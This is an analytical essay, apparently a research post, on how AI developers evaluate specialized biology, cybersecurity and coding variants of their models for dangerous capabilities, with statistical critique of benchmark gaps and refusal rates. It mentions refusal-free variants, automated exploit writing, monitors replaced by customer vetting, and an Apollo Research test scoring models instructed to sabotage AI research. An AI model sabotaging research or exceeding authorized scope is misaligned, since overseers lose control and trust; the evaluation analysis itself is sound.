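The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 comparison of seven companies found that Anthropic and OpenAI had tested helpful-only models, but it found no report of any company testing a model with task-specific fine-tuning. This supports Adler's finding of little public evidence for such tests. In August 2025, OpenAI published its gpt-oss experiment, which showed that such a test is feasible for at least one large model.

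Fine-tuning on the tested skills has not become a visible part of OpenAI's routine testing. The capability assessment for GPT-6 Astra describes prompting, tools and long attempts, but no such fine-tuning. OpenAI calls the results a lower bound and says that more prompting or fine-tuning, among other things, could bring out further abilities. The warning is fair, but readers can't tell from it how far above the lower bound a fine-tuned version might be.

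The table sets the gpt-oss experiment beside two recent rounds of tests.

| Model and tester | Versions tested | Fine-tuned on a tested skill? | Other internal versions mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, by OpenAI (2025) | The release, a refusal-free version, and versions trained in biology and in cybersecurity | Yes | A refusal-free version of o3, used for comparison |
| GPT-6 Astra, by OpenAI (2026) | Pre-release and helpful-only versions | Not reported | "Astra-based models" used by staff |
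| GPT-6.2 Astra, by SecureBio (2026) | Versions of one checkpoint with different safeguards | Not among the versions described | The unreleased railfree variant, which SecureBio tested |

A commenter in the discussion of Adler's essay gave the opinion that companies leave specialized internal versions untested, but named no model and gave no measurements. The claim is plausible, but it isn't evidence of how common such versions are or how much more capable they might be.

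OpenAI has tested at least some of the specialized versions that it offers to customers. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (October 2026) covers its newest biology model. OpenAI ran all four tests that it now uses for the Critical threshold in biology, and separately assessed cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. This testing differs from what Adler asked for, because OpenAI trained the model to be useful to scientists, not to find out how dangerous it could make one.

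Coverage is less clear for versions that stay inside the company. OpenAI says it applies stricter security and monitoring to internal "Astra-based models" and has introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it widely. Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as intended, so they don't replace tests of what it can do. OpenAI's capability assessment has no separate scores for the "Astra-based models", a term that might cover only checkpoints of GPT-6 Astra or might also include versions with other training.

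There is a similar ambiguity about AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI described GPT-6.2 Astra as its first externally released model to reach High in this category. The wording allows for an internal model that reached High earlier, but it isn't evidence that one did.

### "Not reported" and "not done"

A missing result can mean that a company didn't run a test, or that it ran one and didn't publish it. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed xAI as having reported no tests. The institute's comparison later that year listed xAI's tests of Grok 4 on biology, chemistry and hacking. The July entry correctly described what was public at the time, but it wasn't a lasting description of xAI's practice.

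Companies also have reasons to keep some results private. OpenAI says its account of GPT-6 Astra's safeguards summarizes an internal report, which contains further details that might help attackers. The public record doesn't rule out that OpenAI also has unpublished results from task-specific fine-tuning.

But the possibility that a company ran private tests shouldn't count for much in its favor. Outsiders can't check whether those tests used a suitable variant or whether the fine-tuning was done well, and the gpt-oss review showed how much such details can matter. A company could resolve most of the uncertainty without publishing anything dangerous by listing the versions it tested and stating whether it trained any of them on the tested skill.

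## Biology variants compared with the general release

The June 2026 system card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 allows a direct comparison between a specialized biology model and GPT-5.5, the general model it came from. OpenAI ran the same six biological risk tests on both models and on GPT-5.5 Pro, which gets roughly ten times as much computing power per question. Rosalind did noticeably better than GPT-5.5 on one test. The other differences were small and went in both directions.

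### The extra training and what it improved

OpenAI trained Rosalind on additional life-science data and trained it not to refuse sophisticated biology questions. The model still refuses malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI describes Rosalind's abilities outside biology as comparable to GPT-5.5's.

Rosalind beat its parent model on all four tests of useful work that OpenAI reported. Tokens, in the last column, are the chunks of text a model reads and writes.

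| Test | What it covers | Rosalind | GPT-5.5 | Rosalind's token use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedChemBench | Turning molecules into drugs | 27.5% | 25.1% | 7% lower |
| GeneBench | Long analyses of genetic data | 21.6% | 20.4% | 31% lower |
| LifeSciBench | Research tasks from working scientists | 63.4% | 58.8% | 3% higher |
| LabWorkBench | How changes to a lab procedure affect the result | 63.2% | 55.8% | 5% lower |

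These gains are modest. The sample LifeSciBench task in OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* is to critique the evidence behind a gene therapy, which is the sort of work a strong general model can already do fairly well. Joy Jiao, OpenAI's life sciences research lead, made a similar point to the trade magazine R&D World, saying that Rosalind has deeper domain knowledge but that the same workflows "will run well with GPT-5.5" (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI research and product leads detail GPT-Rosalind capabilities and benchmarks*). Jiao also said that outside experts wrote the scoring rubrics, a separate group of experts checked them, and GPT-5.5 graded the answers. It isn't ideal for GPT-5.5 to grade both its own answers and those of the closely related Rosalind, though it is hard to guess which model this would favor.

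### Scores on the risk tests

The first four tests in the next table cover laboratory knowledge and fixing failed experiments, and the last two cover judging or designing biological molecules. "Biorisk knowledge" appears to be the Tacit Knowledge test under another name.

| Risk test | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | 36.4% | 37.3% | 36.73% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 53.31% | 44.1% | 49.58% |
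| Biorisk knowledge | 81.1% | 78.3% | 81.67% |
| Virology troubleshooting | 51.2% | 53.7% | 55.34% |
| Protein binding | 3.13% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| DNA design | 13.64% | 13.82% | 16.5% |

OpenAI wrote that Rosalind met or exceeded GPT-5.5 on every test except virology troubleshooting. But in OpenAI's tables, Rosalind also trailed on ProtocolQA, by 0.9 points, and on DNA design, by 0.18 points.

This is a small slip, because either result could reasonably be called a tie. ProtocolQA has 108 questions, so 0.9 points is about one question. The DNA test has 550 prompts, and the scores correspond to 75 successes for Rosalind and 76 for GPT-5.5. The virology gap is larger, at 2.5 points, but it is also weak evidence that Rosalind is worse. If the two scores were independent, the test would need more than 3,000 questions to clearly distinguish a gap of that size from chance.

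OpenAI gave Rosalind the same High rating in biology and chemistry that it had already given GPT-5.5. One change in the scores might still have mattered if the parent model had been weaker. Rosalind scored just above 80% on Tacit Knowledge and GPT-5.5 scored just below, and OpenAI later used 80% as its level of concern on that test for GPT-6 Astra. If the test had 60 questions, as it did for GPT-6 Astra, the gap between the two models is fewer than two questions. Either a small amount of extra training or chance can therefore move a model across a threshold.

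### How firm the nine-point gap is

TroubleshootingBench is the only test on which Rosalind seems to have scored much higher than the general release. Scientists with PhDs wrote out 52 laboratory protocols they had used themselves, added realistic mistakes, and wrote three questions about each, for a total of 156. The material isn't available online, so the models are unlikely to have memorized it.

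A gap of 9.2 points on 156 questions could still be partly chance. The usual check is the standard error, which estimates how far a result would typically move if OpenAI had used a different set of similar questions. Treating the two models' results as independent gives:

√(0.533 × 0.467 / 156 + 0.441 × 0.559 / 156) ≈ 0.056

The standard error is therefore about 5.6 points. The gap is about 1.6 standard errors, and researchers usually want about two before they treat a gap as more than noise. The 95% range for the true difference on this calculation is wide, and Rosalind could be anywhere from about 2 points worse than GPT-5.5 to about 20 points better.

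But the results aren't independent, because both models answered the same questions. If OpenAI happened to choose a hard set, both scores would fall and the gap between them would change less. A paired comparison accounts for this by using *D*, the share of questions that exactly one of the two models got right. The standard error of the gap *d* over *n* questions is √((*D* − *d*²) / *n*).

| Questions only one model got right | Standard error | Size of the gap |
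|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.5 points | 2.6 standard errors |
| 35% | 4.7 points | 2.0 standard errors |
| 50% | 5.6 points | 1.6 standard errors |

The last row is roughly what would happen if the two models' successes were unrelated. Rosalind is a copy of GPT-5.5 with further training, so the two probably succeed and fail on many of the same questions, and the real figure is more likely to be in the upper rows. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the number of questions that only one of the two models answered correctly, without revealing any of the questions.

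The scores don't match whole numbers of questions (53.31% of 156 is 83.2), so OpenAI probably averaged several runs, which would remove some of the noise. But the three questions about each protocol share their background. At the extreme, if a model always got all three right or all three wrong, the test would in effect have only 52 questions, and the independent estimate would fall from 1.6 standard errors to about 0.9. TroubleshootingBench also gave the largest gain of the six tests, and the largest of several results tends to be an overestimate.

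Rosalind is probably better than GPT-5.5 at this kind of task, but the true improvement could easily be half or twice the published figure.

### Skill, refusals and computing power

Even a real difference between Rosalind's and GPT-5.5's scores might not reflect a difference in skill. OpenAI trained Rosalind to answer biology questions that GPT-5.5 might refuse, and it doesn't state in the system card whether the version of GPT-5.5 it tested could refuse. If that version could, it may have lost points by refusing questions it could have answered correctly.

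A fairly low refusal rate could explain the gap. If the two models were equally skilled and would each get 53.31% right when they always tried, GPT-5.5 would score 44.1% if it refused about 17% of the questions. GPT-6 Astra refused about 15% of TroubleshootingBench in OpenAI's later tests, so a rate like this is quite possible. SecureBio found much higher rates in some general models on other biology tests, with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4 refusing between 35% and 90% of the questions on molecular biology and human pathology.

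The LabWorkBench results are a reason to think that skill explains at least part of the gap. Rosalind led by 7.4 points on this benchmark, which also tests whether a model understands what makes laboratory work succeed or fail. Its questions come from changes that scientists made to ordinary procedures, so they should cause fewer refusals. OpenAI set out to make Rosalind better at laboratory work, and Rosalind's score rose most on the risk test closest to that goal, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

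GPT-5.5 Pro is a useful comparison because it uses more computing power than GPT-5.5 but lacks Rosalind's extra biology training. It scored 5.5 points higher than GPT-5.5 on TroubleshootingBench, about 60% of Rosalind's lead over GPT-5.5. It also scored higher than Rosalind on the other three laboratory tests and on DNA design. Evaluators who gave the general release enough computing power would have found at least as much ability as Rosalind showed on most of these tests, but would have fallen about 4 points short on TroubleshootingBench.

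OpenAI expected Rosalind to trail GPT-5.5 Pro in some areas because it had not trained Rosalind specifically on virology or on creating biological threats. This explanation is sensible, but it means the scores are evidence only about a model trained to help drug researchers. A variant trained on virology could score quite differently, and the six tests don't provide a good estimate of how it would do.

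### The two design tests

In Rosalind's system card, OpenAI gives a level of concern for only two of the six tests, protein binding and DNA design. The level for protein binding is 50%. The level for DNA design is beating Ledidi, a free design program, 80% of the time. Rosalind is far below both levels, which is probably the strongest published evidence that it stays under the Critical threshold.

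The protein test is odd, though. Each problem has five candidates, exactly one of which binds, but the model isn't told that there is only one. OpenAI reports the score as pass@4, which normally counts a problem as solved if any of four attempts succeeds. A model that picked one candidate at random each time would be right on 20% of attempts and would solve about 59% of the problems within four attempts. That is above OpenAI's level of concern, yet the three models scored between 0% and 3.13%.

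The most likely reason is that the models usually named several candidates, or none, and the grader marked those answers wrong. If so, the test partly measures whether a model guesses how many binders there are. A low score is then weaker evidence that a model lacks skill than it seems, and a model could pass 50% by learning to always choose exactly one. OpenAI chose candidates that AlphaFold 2, a structure-prediction program from Google DeepMind, had already rated as likely binders, so the problems are difficult, but the format makes it hard to tell how difficult.

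On this test, Rosalind's lead over its parent, GPT-5.5, is small in absolute terms but may not be due to chance. If OpenAI set one problem for each of the 492 binding sites in its data, Rosalind solved about 15 and GPT-5.5 solved 2, a gap of roughly three standard errors. The lead could reflect slightly more knowledge of proteins or just a greater tendency to name a single candidate.

### What OpenAI did not test separately

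OpenAI did not reassess Rosalind-5.5 for AI self-improvement. It relied on GPT-5.5's result, which was below High, and reasoned that extra biology data has nothing to do with AI research. This reasoning is probably right for this model, but it depends on knowing what went into the training. It would be harder to defend for a variant that also had extra training in coding or in running long projects.

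OpenAI says Rosalind is at or below GPT-5.5's level in cybersecurity but gives no scores. It also published no results for a version of Rosalind without its remaining refusals. Rosalind may have refused some of the risk-test questions because they were too close to weapons work, so the table might understate Rosalind's skill as well as GPT-5.5's.

The tests also don't include a trial with people, so a 9-point gain on written questions doesn't show how much more a novice or an expert could accomplish. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss on the dangerous skills themselves, but it doesn't report doing the same with Rosalind.

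### Vetting in place of blocking

OpenAI's more widely available flagship models have automated monitors that can block a dangerous answer as the model produces it. OpenAI chose not to use this blocking for Rosalind-5.5. It relied instead on vetting customers, the refusals that remained in the model, monitoring for misuse after access begins, and contracts requiring customers to meet security standards. Its Safety Advisory Group approved the plan.

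The practical reason for this is that legitimate research on viruses or toxins can look a lot like misuse, and a blocker that kept interrupting scientists would defeat the purpose of the product. But approved users then get a model that refuses less and also has one fewer layer of protection. This change may matter more than whether Rosalind scores a few points above or below GPT-5.5. If someone malicious gained access to an approved customer's account, OpenAI might notice the misuse only after the model had answered.

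Access has also widened quickly. In April 2026 OpenAI offered the first Rosalind model only to qualified business customers in the United States. In May, OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced access for vetted developers and US government partners, and in June eligible organizations outside the United States could join the research preview. By October, OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* had set out a plan for university laboratories. All users still have to qualify, but this safeguard gets harder to maintain as the organizations grow in number and variety. For example, a small academic laboratory may not have the security department that a large drug company usually has.

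### Earlier and later Rosalind models

The first GPT-Rosalind, released in April 2026, has much less public documentation. OpenAI's launch post doesn't mention a system card or report any dangerous capability evaluation. OpenAI may have run such tests privately, but readers couldn't tell from the post whether the model was more or less capable at a dangerous skill than GPT-5.4, the general model at the time.

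The launch post does report scores for useful work. The model beat GPT-5.4 on 6 of the 11 tasks in LABBench2, a benchmark of research skills, with the biggest improvement in planning the reagents for molecular cloning. On BixBench, a test of biological data analysis, it scored 0.751 against GPT-5.4's 0.732. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, tested the model on unpublished RNA sequences and compared its results with 57 past scores from human experts. The model's best submission out of ten ranked above the 95th percentile for prediction and around the 84th for generating sequences. OpenAI gives no GPT-5.4 result for this test, so it is unclear whether the extra training was responsible for the model's performance.

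OpenAI has published more about the later versions. For GPT-Rosalind-6, released in October 2026, it kept the four laboratory tests and replaced the protein-binding and DNA tests with four tests that involve predicting experimental results.

On October 10 the website TestingCatalog noticed another name, "gpt-rosalind-discovery", on OpenAI's price page, next to an existing research version at the same price. 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI全新生命科学模型曝光，或瞄准AI制药* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, found no official description of it at the time. It could have been a separate model, a tuned version of an existing one, or a different way to sell the same model. Outsiders can't match a test result to the product until they know which it is.

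The general models seem to have caught up with Rosalind-5.5 within about three months. GPT-6 Astra, tested in September, scored higher on ProtocolQA (41.36% against 36.4%) and virology troubleshooting (55.78% against 51.2%). It scored lower on the other two laboratory tests, Tacit Knowledge and TroubleshootingBench, where it refused many questions. Excluding those questions, it scored about 86% and 57% respectively, both above Rosalind's results. The comparison assumes that OpenAI ran the tests the same way both times and that the refused questions were no harder than the rest. A newer general model also overtook OpenAI's specialist in programming contests. GPT-Rosalind-6 may have put the biology specialist ahead again.

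### Narrower biology models

AI developers have also built models that do little except biology. OpenAI made one of them, GPT-4b micro, by taking a scaled-down version of its general model GPT-4o and training it further, mostly on protein sequences. OpenAI worked with Retro Biosciences, a company that studies aging, and the two published their results in August 2025.

Retro used the model to redesign two natural proteins that help turn adult cells back into stem cells. In laboratory tests, the redesigned proteins raised markers of that change more than 50-fold compared with the natural versions. For one of the proteins, over 30% of the model's suggestions outperformed the original, whereas conventional searches typically succeed less than 10% of the time. These gains are much larger than any of Rosalind's, but they are measured against natural proteins and older methods. OpenAI didn't report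 results for GPT-4o, the parent model, on the same task, so the gains don't show how much the variant improves on it. The announcement also contained no dangerous capability evaluation.

Google DeepMind's best-known biology models aren't variants in the usual sense, because DeepMind trained them on biological data and did not start from a chatbot. It compared them with other specialized tools:

- AlphaFold 3 (2024) predicts the structures that proteins form with other molecules. DeepMind reported at least a 50% improvement over existing methods for some of these interactions.
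- AlphaProteo (2024) designs proteins that bind to a chosen target. On seven targets, its designs bound between 3 and 300 times more strongly than those from the best earlier methods.
- AlphaGenome (2025) predicts what stretches of DNA do. At its launch, it beat the best outside models on 22 of 24 tests of single sequences, and matched or beat them on 24 of 26 tests of the effects of mutations.

DeepMind considered misuse before releasing AlphaFold 3, consulting more than 50 experts, including biosecurity specialists, about the model's abilities and risks. However, none of the three launches seems to have come with scores on dangerous tasks like those OpenAI published for Rosalind. Expert consultation can identify serious problems and may be the best option when no good test exists, but it doesn't give outsiders a score to compare with the next model's.

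The tests for Rosalind wouldn't work on these models. AlphaGenome, for example, can't answer a question about a failed experiment. Evaluators would need to test the models' predictions or designs directly, ideally also after fine-tuning the models on other biological data. They would also need to consider the person using the model, since a very accurate protein model may be of little use to someone who can't judge or carry out its suggestions.

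General models could reduce that last difficulty by operating narrow models. Alongside the first GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI released a plugin that connects its models to more than 50 scientific tools and databases, and customers can also use it with the general release. A general model with good tools might therefore match a specialized variant without extra training, which tests of the two without tools would miss.

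The general models are also beginning to do some of the narrow models' work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that GPT-6 models can design proteins using reasoning and code, without calling on specialized biology programs to generate the designs, and that laboratory tests found evidence of binding across five targets. OpenAI added that an internal research model "matched or outperformed specialized models on many protein design tasks", according to a passage of the announcement quoted on a Japanese AI news site in らぼまる's *OpenAI、GPT-6が専用モデルなしでタンパク質構造と配列を設計できると発表* (2026).

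## Coding and cybersecurity variants compared with the general release

GPT-Rosalind gained biology training and lost some refusals in the same release, so its scores don't clearly separate the effects of the two changes. OpenAI's cybersecurity variants are more informative because one of them, GPT-5.5-Cyber, came out in two stages. The May 2026 preview mainly refused less. The full version in June was also more skilled, and it beat its parent model on all three hacking tests that OpenAI reported. Results for OpenAI's coding models are more mixed. Anthropic's Mythos models, often mentioned alongside these variants, are general models with restricted access.

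### GPT-5.4-Cyber and GPT-5.5-Cyber

OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber on April 14, 2026, to the highest tier of Trusted Access for Cyber, a program that loosens restrictions for people who can show they work in computer defense. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes the model as "purposely fine-tuned for additional cyber capabilities and with fewer capability restrictions", so OpenAI meant to change both what the model can do and what it refuses. The one new skill OpenAI named was analyzing compiled software without the source code, which defenders do when they study malware.

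OpenAI gave no benchmark scores at the launch. It had already classified the parent model, GPT-5.4, as High for cybersecurity, but it did not rate the variant separately or mention a system card. OpenAI also gave the variant to two government testers, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Neither seems to have published a result, so outsiders have only OpenAI's description of the variant.

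OpenAI gave a much clearer account of what had changed in the next variant. It explained in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) that it had trained the May preview mainly to be more permissive and did not intend a significant increase in capability. In one example, the models were asked to try an existing exploit on a live target. GPT-5.5 under trusted access declined and suggested a defensive check, while GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote the test and ran it on a practice server.

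The one score available for the preview supports OpenAI's account. On CyberGym, where models must reproduce known software vulnerabilities, the preview scored 81.9% and GPT-5.5 81.8%, according to SoftwareReviews' *GPT-5.5-Cyber*.

OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) introduced the full version on June 22 and called it more permissive and more capable. The last column of the table gives a rough estimate of how many tasks a test would need for the gap between the two models to exceed two standard errors, assuming their results are independent.

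| Test | Type of task | GPT-5.5 | Full GPT-5.5-Cyber | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproducing known vulnerabilities | 81.8% | 85.6% | About 750 |
| ExploitGym | Turning known vulnerabilities into working exploits | 25.95% | 39.5% | About 95 |
| SEC-bench Pro | Finding vulnerabilities in complex software over long runs | 63.1% | 69.8% | About 400 |

OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of tasks. Even a fairly small test would make chance an unlikely explanation for the ExploitGym gap, but it would take a large test to do the same for the CyberGym gap. Both models attempted the same tasks, so the number needed is probably somewhat lower than these estimates.

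The preview is close to the intermediate version that researchers need, which is a copy of the parent that refuses less but has gained little skill. It scored 0.1 points higher than GPT-5.5 on CyberGym, and the full version scored 3.8 points higher. Nearly all of the full version's gain on this test therefore seems to come from added skill.

The same reasoning doesn't extend to the other two tests, because OpenAI gave no scores for the preview on either. ExploitGym has the largest gain, at 13.55 points, but it requires working exploits, which GPT-5.5 might sometimes decline to write. Some of the gain could therefore reflect greater willingness to write exploits, not greater skill. OpenAI could settle this by running the preview on ExploitGym or publishing GPT-5.5's refusal rate there.

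### GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber

By August, OpenAI had divided its access program, now called Daybreak, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, without the outer filters that block cybersecurity requests. Daybreak Red gives them GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialized variant that OpenAI made by training Sol further. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each model completes requests for advanced offensive security work.

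| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, all safeguards on | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Removing the outer filters made a difference of only half a point. Almost all of Sol's refusals on these requests come from its own training, so OpenAI had to change the weights to remove them. GPT-5.5-Cyber still refused more than two in five requests, even though OpenAI had trained it to be permissive.

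The difference in skill is less one-sided. OpenAI described four comparisons between GPT-5.6-Cyber and Sol:

- On ExploitGym, GPT-5.6-Cyber did better.
- On an internal test of finding previously unknown vulnerabilities and judging how severe they are, GPT-5.6-Cyber also did better, which OpenAI attributes to its specialized training.
- On an internal test that combines finding vulnerabilities with writing reports about them, Sol did better. OpenAI thinks the variant lost points because it sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports.
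- On ExploitBench, which uses harder exploit-development tasks, Sol did better within the standard limit of 300 turns. The gap narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600.

The Next Web concluded that the specialist is better at the narrow offensive task but not at every related task, which seems fair. The ExploitBench result also shows how a test's budget can change the comparison. GPT-5.6-Cyber tends to reason at greater length than Sol, so a limit on turns may hurt its performance more. Evaluators who used only the standard setting would have concluded that the variant was weaker at this task and might have missed what it could do with more time.

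Sol completed only 2% of requests for similar work, and it would have had little chance of winning on ExploitBench if it had refused as often there. It evidently attempts these tasks in a test environment, even though it declines similar requests from users. The variant's lead on ExploitGym is therefore more likely due to greater skill than to fewer refusals, although OpenAI didn't publish refusal rates for either benchmark. The August ExploitGym results aren't comparable with the June results because OpenAI had since built its own version of the test.

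OpenAI also used GPT-5.6-Cyber on real software, where it found two unknown vulnerabilities in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and more than 400 in the kernel of a popular operating system. These results are much more impressive than a few points on a benchmark, but OpenAI doesn't report testing Sol on the same software, so the general model might have been able to find some or all of the vulnerabilities too.

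Before launch, OpenAI rated GPT-5.6-Cyber High, the same as Sol. It said the variant had improved on some tasks it was directly trained for, but not enough to reach Critical. OpenAI promised to publish a system card later, so customers had the model before readers could check the evidence for its rating.

The newest variant is GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI launched on November 5 with a system card. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model built to keep vulnerability research* (Riley, 2026) identifies its parent as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* says had already reached Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the variant as more capable at finding and fixing vulnerabilities and says that OpenAI trained it to stay within the scope that researchers set. Unlike the training of earlier variants, this training is meant to make the model less willing to go beyond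 what a user has authorized.

Much of GPT-6 Cyber's capability probably comes from its parent model. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges built around real systems, while Sol solved 34. Both are general models, so this large increase did not come from a specialized cyber release.

### Codex and the general models

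Codex is OpenAI's line of models for programming. Finding flaws in software takes many of the same skills as writing it, so training these models to code could also increase a dangerous capability, even though OpenAI doesn't offer them as hacking tools.

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that scores on capture-the-flag challenges rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is both newer and more specialized than GPT-5, and the two scores can't show how much each difference contributed to the increase. OpenAI still rated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High for cybersecurity.

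GPT-5.2 allows a better comparison because it has a general version, GPT-5.2 Thinking, and a coding version, GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI said the coding version had "significantly stronger cybersecurity capabilities" but was still below the High threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) gives results for both versions on Cyber Range, a set of 15 simulated networks in which a model must carry out an attack from start to finish. A model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. GPT-5.2-Codex passed 53% of the scenarios and GPT-5.2 Thinking passed 47%.

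Even this small difference is doubtful. OpenAI didn't run GPT-5.2 Thinking on four of the 15 scenarios, and the model's 47% score counts those four as failures. OpenAI did run GPT-5.2-Codex on those four, and it failed them all. On the 11 scenarios both models attempted, GPT-5.2-Codex passed eight and GPT-5.2 Thinking passed seven.

The two models differ on one scenario, Leaked Token. OpenAI repaired it after finding an unintended weakness around the time of GPT-5.2-Codex's release, and doesn't say whether it then reran the older models. The older GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also passed nine of the 15 scenarios, one more than GPT-5.2-Codex, so a difference of one scenario is weak evidence that one model is more capable than another.

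Irregular tested the same two models and found that the general model scored as high as or higher than the coding model. The table shows average success rates and also includes GPT-5.3-Codex, the next coding model.

| Type of challenge | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated attacks on networks | 100% | 68% | 86% |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 80% | 75% | 72% |
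| Avoiding detection | 53% | 52% | 53% |

Irregular used only some of its challenges. It also ran GPT-5.2 Thinking in its own agent software and GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenAI's Codex tool, and that difference could easily account for several points. The results are a good reason not to assume that a coding variant must be more dangerous than its parent, though they don't prove that the general models are better at hacking. When Apollo Research, a safety lab, instructed models to sabotage AI research tasks, the general model again scored higher, with 0.75 out of 1 for GPT-5.2 and 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex.

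The clearest difference between the two versions of GPT-5.2 is how readily they answer biology questions. On the Tacit Knowledge test, GPT-5.2 Thinking refused or gave a deliberately limited answer to 30% of the questions, compared with 0.1% for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI says this is why GPT-5.2 Thinking scored lower. A team training a model for programming would probably not think to check how it handles questions about pathogens.

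### The first High rating for cybersecurity

GPT-5.3-Codex, released on February 5, 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI defines a High model as one that removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice.

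OpenAI used three tests, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach its marks on all of them:

- On professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, it matched GPT-5.2-Codex.
- On CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can consistently exploit flaws in web applications, it scored 90% against GPT-5.2-Codex's 87%.
- On Cyber Range, it passed 12 of the 15 scenarios, compared with eight for GPT-5.2-Codex.

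OpenAI considers success on all three necessary but not sufficient for High. It wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold and was applying the safeguards as a precaution. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was less guarded in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), calling it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity".

GPT-5.3-Codex only narrowly outperformed the previous coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, on some evaluations. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it lacked consistency, which CVE-Bench is supposed to measure. The two models' scores on that benchmark differ by 3 points, or about three successes in 102 attempts, since OpenAI ran 34 of its challenges three times each. The improvement on Cyber Range is more convincing because GPT-5.3-Codex passed three scenarios that no earlier model had passed.

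Outside testing produced more modest findings. GPT-5.3-Codex completed none of the scenarios in Irregular's CyScenarioBench, a test of planning and carrying out multi-stage operations. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* found that the model would give operators a notable boost, particularly moderately skilled ones, but described the boost as similar to that from GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.2.

OpenAI did not rate its general model, GPT-5.2, High at the same time as GPT-5.3-Codex. Its safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex sent suspicious requests to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* calls less cyber-capable. GPT-5.3 Instant, the fast general model with the same version number as the Codex model, was not rated High either. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), GPT-5.5 Instant in May was the first Instant model treated as High. The general line reached High with GPT-5.4.

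For a short time, a specialized model had a higher risk rating than any of OpenAI's general releases. If OpenAI had tested only its general models that February, it would have had no High result and no reason under its own policy to add the safeguards. Of all the Codex releases, this one provides the strongest practical argument for testing variants.

Coding training may not explain why OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High for cybersecurity, because the model was newer than GPT-5.2 as well as more specialized. OpenAI describes it as combining the coding performance of GPT-5.2-Codex with the reasoning and professional knowledge of GPT-5.2. OpenAI published no cybersecurity comparison with a general reasoning model of the same generation, and a general GPT-5.3 with the same reasoning ability might have reached High too.

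### Mythos and Fable

Claude Mythos Preview is a general model, though its restricted release and reputation for hacking make it easy to mistake for a cybersecurity variant. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only about 40 organizations access to it. Anthropic had warned that the model was too good at finding and exploiting security flaws for a wide release, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

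Later Mythos models have the same weights as their Fable counterparts and differ only in safeguards, so comparing the two on a hacking test would measure how much the safeguards block, not the effect of specialized training. Anthropic's published results from tests of dangerous skills are mainly for Mythos.

Sol under Daybreak Blue is OpenAI's closest equivalent to Mythos, because approved customers get the general model with fewer outer safeguards. GPT-5.6-Cyber has different weights, so evaluators have to test it separately to know what it can do.

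Access restrictions also don't show how a model ranks in capability. GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks and Mythos Preview passed 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GPT-5.5 was more widely available, though AISI cautions that its results don't necessarily reflect what ordinary users can get from a model. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, and GPT-5.5 later did so in two of ten attempts.

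A specialized variant can still change which company ranks first. On CyberGym, The Decoder lists OpenAI's full GPT-5.5-Cyber at 85.6%, Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 83.8%, and OpenAI's general GPT-5.5 at 81.8%. A ranking of general models alone would have put Anthropic ahead, even though OpenAI had released a higher-scoring model to customers. However, these gaps are small, and the two companies may not run the test in the same way.

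### Comparisons by outside testers

The best evidence on cybersecurity variants comes from OpenAI, which trains the models, chooses the tests and decides what to publish. AISI's published scores on its expert tasks cover only general models. GPT-5.4 scored 52.4% and GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%, so one new generation can raise the result by 19 percentage points, but these scores don't measure how much further cybersecurity training would add to either model's result.

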